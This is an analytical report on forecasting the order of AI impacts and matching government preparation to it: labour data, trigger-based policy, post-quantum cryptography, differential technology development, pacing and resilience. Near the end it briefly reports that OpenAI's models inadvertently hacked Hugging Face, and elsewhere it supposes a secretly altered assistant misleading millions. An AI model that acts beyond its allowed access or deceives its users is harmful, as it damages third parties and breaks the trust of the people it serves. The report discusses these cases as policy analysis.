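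Job losses could change the politics of AI faster than electricity bills could. Fairlie and Wu collect warnings about young workers from Bill Gates and Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, along with Jensen Huang's reply that talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense". When prominent people disagree publicly, voters are likely to blame AI for a weak job market even if remote work or interest rates caused it. AI can therefore affect politics before it affects the economy.

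### Telling a slow effect from an absent one

Low figures today fit both a slow effect and no effect. The two possibilities differ in what should happen next:

| Area | If AI's effect is slow | If AI has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs | The gap spreads to older workers and grows most at firms that use AI heavily | The gap levels off, or closes where staff return to the office |
| Productivity | Heavy users pull ahead, and national gains last when hiring recovers | Productivity growth falls back when hiring recovers |
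| Persuasion | Trials in real campaigns find lasting changes among the voters reached | Trials find no change even among those voters |
| Politics | More people name AI as a main national problem and vote accordingly | Concern stays high in polls but rarely affects votes |

The evidence on work suggests that AI is having a slow effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found a faint version of the gap among workers up to the age of 34. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers were already changing what people do, even though average pay and hours had not changed. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but they were too few to affect the average.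 These changes suggest that AI is having some effect, because employers would otherwise have little reason to reorganise work around it.

National indicators are less informative. In May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found strong evidence of an economic transformation in two of 12 indicators, mild evidence in three and none in seven. One of the two with strong evidence was the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. That share has been rising since long before ChatGPT, so it can't show that AI is responsible unless the rise speeds up. The Federal Reserve (2026) suggests watching whether AI's effects spread from investment to jobs and productivity, and whether the gap narrows between optimism in financial markets and the small changes in output and employment.

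The J-curve is hard to test without a deadline because it predicts low productivity today. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity in factories, so a few years without gains are weak evidence against it. But its supporters can say which firms should improve first and by when. If firms that reorganised around AI in 2025 are no more productive than similar firms by 2028, the case that the gains are only delayed will be much weaker, at least for the AI systems those firms adopted.

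## What preparation follows from an expected order

Some preparations for AGI are useful whichever AI impacts come first, so governments can start on them now. Others help only if a particular change arrives before AGI. For those, planners need either a confident forecast of the order or a way to wait for evidence and still have time to prepare.

### Which preparations depend on the order

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments, whatever they believe about timelines, invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking what they can do, and international forums. None of these investments depends on one kind of AI. A team that tests models for hacking skills this year can test them for something else next year, even if developers have switched to a different method.

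Such investments still have a cost. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present problems, that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and that planners can justify almost any precaution by citing a large enough catastrophe.

The table rates five preparations on the three paths that Forethought describes. Forethought recommends some of the preparations but doesn't rate them, so the ratings are rough judgements.

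| Preparation | Silent intelligence explosion | Turbocharged economy | Epistemics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI models and essential systems from attack | High | High | High |
| Government teams that test and monitor AI | High | High | Medium |
| Income support that can expand quickly | Low | High | Medium |
| Law for AI agents | Low | High | Medium |
| Large-scale automated safety research | High | Medium | Medium |

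Security is valuable on every path, but for different reasons. On the silent path, a thief who copied the leading model could start a second intelligence explosion. In a turbocharged economy, attackers could hijack the agents that companies rely on. If AI changes reasoning first, someone who secretly altered a popular assistant could mislead millions of people.

Testing teams matter most on the silent path, where tests inside AI companies may be the only warning. In a turbocharged economy, they would help governments keep up with industry. On the epistemics-first path, they would check whether assistants are honest, but journalists and citizens with good AI tools could do part of that work.

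Income support has little value on the silent path because mass unemployment would come only after superintelligence, which would also change what help people needed. Income support is essential in a turbocharged economy, where many workers lose their jobs years before AGI. Better reasoning tools would replace some analysts and advisers, but wouldn't necessarily cause unemployment on the same scale.

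Law for AI agents would settle questions such as who pays when an agent signs a bad contract. Courts would see few such cases before a silent explosion but many in a turbocharged economy. On the epistemics-first path, the most useful law would be narrower, such as one requiring assistants to put their users' interests above those of the company that runs them.

Automated safety research is most urgent on the silent path because people would be too slow to do the work themselves. A turbocharged economy would also require it, but researchers would have years of experience with human-level agents before the intelligence explosion began. If AI improved foresight and coordination first, developers might agree to slow down, which would give researchers more time.

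A low rating on one path doesn't justify waiting until that path is clear. Sarma and colleagues warn that governments need years of legislative and administrative work to fund higher unemployment benefits, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. If AI displaces workers suddenly, retraining may not help much, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

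### Triggers instead of dates

A government can do the slow groundwork early and put off the expensive part until there is evidence that it will be needed. This requires an indicator, which is something the government measures regularly, and a trigger, which is a result that sets off a prepared response.

Sarma and colleagues argue that different policies should respond to different kinds of evidence. Security policy should respond to what models can do before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Jobs policy can respond to effects statisticians observe. Support for research and training should continue regardless, because stopping and restarting it is costly.

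The 50% threshold in the table comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the other triggers are hypothetical.

| Area | Indicator | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Hacking tests on unreleased models | A model finds serious flaws in essential software by itself | Maintainers get early access and paid help with repairs |
| Jobs | Employment of young workers in exposed occupations | The decline spreads to workers over 35 for two quarters | Unemployment benefits last longer in those occupations |
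| AI research | Share of research that AI has substantially automated | More than 50% | Agencies revise every plan that assumes AGI is far off |

An example shows why this can be better than building everything now. Suppose a full system of income support costs 10, and is worth 30 if AI causes mass unemployment before AGI and nothing otherwise. If the chance of that unemployment is 30%, building the system now loses 1 on average (0.3 × 30 − 10). If the government instead spends 1 on groundwork and the other 9 only when the trigger is met, it gains 5.3 on average (0.3 × 21 − 1). The gain falls to about 2.2 if the trigger misses half of the cases in which support is needed. If the trigger also goes off in a fifth of the cases in which support isn't needed, the gain falls to 0.9, which is still better than building everything now or doing nothing.

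Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and reached many other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy dramatically. When a milestone arrives, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore see indicators mainly as a way to organise regular assessment.

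That caution applies more to some responses than to others. Since the 1970s the United States has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. The measure is simple, and the extension ends when unemployment falls. Halting a company's training run is much more disruptive and depends on contested evidence, so a trigger for it should probably require officials to meet and decide by a fixed date.

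Governments also need to check the indicators often enough. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests, they would grow tenfold between annual reviews.

### Early notice in cryptography

The move to new encryption in December 2026 is the clearest case so far of governments and companies acting on an AI capability before it did any harm. The first public sign came on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

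The NSA issued its warning on 2 December. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's guidance in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, said the American advice showed the importance of the timelines the NCSC had already set. Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), adding that they had originally planned to finish their own move to post-quantum cryptography several years from now.

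The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for when such a move is urgent. Data is at risk if

years the data must stay secret + years the move will take > years until someone can break the old encryption

because an attacker can record messages now and read them later. Suppose that medical records must stay secret for ten years, the move takes four, and the old method will fail in twelve. The records that a hospital sends in the last two years before it switches will become readable too soon. If AI brings the failure forward to year six, everything the hospital sends before it switches is at risk. Finishing the move in one year instead of four would then reduce the exposed records from four years' worth to one.

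Forecasting contributed to this response because the new standards were ready in time, but they were developed in anticipation of quantum computers, not AI. Testing showed that the threat had arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for security, in which a demonstrated capability triggers the switch to a replacement prepared in advance.

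The ability to replace any cryptographic method might have helped more than a forecast of which would fail first. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this "agility" as the real measure of readiness. An agile system lets engineers swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything around it. HAWK shows why this is useful, because its designers built it to resist quantum computers and AI weakened it anyway.

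Few other early impacts will be this easy to prepare for. Experts have already agreed on a replacement, and a handful of large companies can install it across much of the internet. Unemployment and biased AI assistants have no such standard fix.

### Trying to change the order

The order of AI impacts isn't fixed, so planners can also try to improve it. Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He doubted that humanity could give up a feasible technology altogether, but thought people could influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He called for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted defences against weapons based on nanotechnology to be in place before many countries could build them.

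Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce the risks from other technologies. A safety technology makes a risky technology itself less dangerous, a defensive technology limits the harm the risky one does, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. Low-emission energy is a substitute that governments have deliberately brought forward. In AI, a method for detecting deception in a model would be a safety technology, and automatic repair of software flaws would be a defensive one.

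Forethought applies the principle to whole AI impacts. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, especially tools for reasoning and coordination. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) collects ideas for such tools, two of which show what this would mean in practice.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes "ambient superforecasting", which would make a good forecast as easy to get as a search result. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years, and the system would turn this into several precise questions whose answers people could later check. For each, it would look up how often similar things had happened, search for other relevant information and estimate a probability. It would explain the results, including how the precise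 questions might differ from what the user had in mind.

Forethought thinks a basic AI forecasting tool is already possible, since current systems forecast about as well as strong human forecasters. Developers can improve these systems by scoring their predictions, or by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. But Forethought admits that the most important questions are often the ones where past cases help least. The order of AI impacts is one of these questions, so a tool that predicts elections very well could still get it wrong.

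Another sketch, in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes how organisations could prove, without revealing their secrets, that they are keeping a promise. Suppose two AI companies agree not to train any model above a certain size for three months. They jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it must answer. The auditor searches all of one company's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It reports its conclusions to both companies, along with how complete its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. The auditor's servers then delete the records.

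This auditor is harder to build than a forecasting tool because it would have to recognise forged records. In the most ambitious version, both companies could also verify that the hardware was running the agreed program and couldn't leak anything. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits, where mistakes matter less than in a treaty.

### Whether a funder can shift the order

A $100 million fund is about 0.01% of what the five largest investors in AI will probably spend in 2026, so it can't noticeably change how fast general models improve. The tools in Forethought's sketches run on those models, so when the tools become feasible depends mostly on those companies.

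A funder has more influence over the delay between a capability and its use. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration unaided. It is less confident about confidential monitoring and tools for diplomacy. Confidential monitoring needs large early investments and mainly benefits people who don't pay for it, and governments may be slow to adopt diplomatic tools. A modest fund could make up most of the spending in such areas. ARIA, a British government research agency, already funds open-source tools and basic research to help AI agents deal with one another securely. A researcher interviewed in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* says that agents can now negotiate, carry out and enforce agreements.

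The money may be better spent on earning trust in the tools than on building them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones, which developers can't speed up in the same way because a forecasting service needs three years to build a three-year public record. Funders who want such tools to matter before AGI should therefore start publishing and scoring predictions now, even if later models will make much better ones.

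The same tools could also be misused. An auditor that helps two companies verify a safety agreement could also help them verify a price-fixing agreement, and conspirators could use it to check that nobody had betrayed a coup. If better forecasts always cost more, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on public reasoning proposes a tool to rate the reliability of public figures' past statements, but notes that unreliable figures would have reason to discredit it or create rival ratings.

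AI tools for forecasting and planning could also speed up dangerous work. An AI company could use a forecasting system to choose its most promising experiments, which would bring the intelligence explosion closer. Funders can reduce this risk by supporting tools for a particular use, such as checking compliance with treaties, rather than general improvements in planning. They can't eliminate the risk, because a company can often adapt a tool for other uses.

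Forethought replies that someone will almost certainly develop coordination tools anyway, with less concern for the risks. That is a good argument for influencing their design and who gets access to them, but a weaker one for speeding them up, because if the tools are coming anyway, funding them only brings both the benefits and the harms sooner.

### Pacing AI or strengthening society

The other half of Bostrom's proposal is to slow the most dangerous work, and some AI companies' leaders now support a version of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

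The proposal makes most sense if AI research is automated early, because slower institutions would then have less time to adapt between one model and the next. A single 90-day wait gives testers time to examine a model and engineers time for urgent repairs, while governments need far longer to reform unemployment benefits. But repeated waits add up. If a company builds a much stronger model every six months and makes no progress on the next one while it waits 90 days, four generations take three years instead of two. A reform that takes two and a half years would then be ready before the fourth generation. In practice, people would keep working during the wait, so the delay would be smaller.

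Rivals who don't wait would gain ground. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would benefit from rules they had helped to write. In their own statement on cryptography, the companies warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Amodei's wait would apply to building new models, not to testing existing ones, so the two positions are compatible. But pacing has the same problem unless other countries agree to it and someone can check that they comply. Confidential monitoring would help with this, which is a reason to want it early.

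Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience includes well-maintained software, replaceable encryption, backup systems in hospitals and benefits for people who lose their jobs. The case for it is strongest if AI's effects come mainly through gradual, widespread use, as these researchers expect. Repairing a program makes it safer against all models, including those that people have already downloaded, which pacing does not affect.

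Computer security needs to be resilient under almost any expected order of AI impacts, because attacks spread quickly once models can carry them out. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a letter whose signatories predicted more frequent and more complex AI cyberattacks within months. In July, OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Better defences at Hugging Face or closer monitoring at OpenAI might have limited the damage.

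Resilience would help least on the silent path, because repairing known flaws offers little protection from a superintelligence that can find new ones. Someone who expects that path should put more effort into pacing. Someone who expects a turbocharged economy has more reason to work on resilience, since people would face years of disruption from systems no longer at the frontier. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed strengthens the case for pacing, but the case for resilience in security remains as strong because the harms there have already begun.

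### When the forecast of order is wrong

A wrong forecast of the order can be worse than no forecast. A government that relied on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario would have prepared for powerful AI propaganda and a divided internet by 2026, neither of which has visibly arrived. A government that relied on LEAP's experts would have expected AI to make little difference to the hardest mathematics until the late 2030s, so it might have seen no urgency in preparing for AI that finds mathematical weaknesses in encryption.

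Overconfidence about the order is the most harmful mistake. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of money between preparing for impact A and impact B, only the one that comes first matters, and the benefit of preparing for it is the square root of the money spent on it. An equal split gives a benefit of 7.1 whichever comes first. If A has a 70% chance of coming first, the best plan spends about 84 on A and 16 on B, for an average benefit of 7.6. If the true chance is only 30%, the same plan gives an average of 5.5. Compared with an equal split, the planner gains about 8% if the forecast is right and loses about 22% if it is backwards.

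Forecasts can also influence the order they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began in the 1960s as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. The chip industry later used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up. Similarly, a widely believed forecast that AI research will be automated first could help bring that about by drawing money and talent into automating it.

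Attempts to change the order of AI impacts need stronger evidence than attempts to prepare for it, because mistakes in changing it are harder to correct. A government that trains too many security staff can give them other work, and one that passes an income-support law too early can leave it unused. But a funder who speeds up a planning tool in the hope of better public decisions can't take it back if an authoritarian government is the first to use it well.
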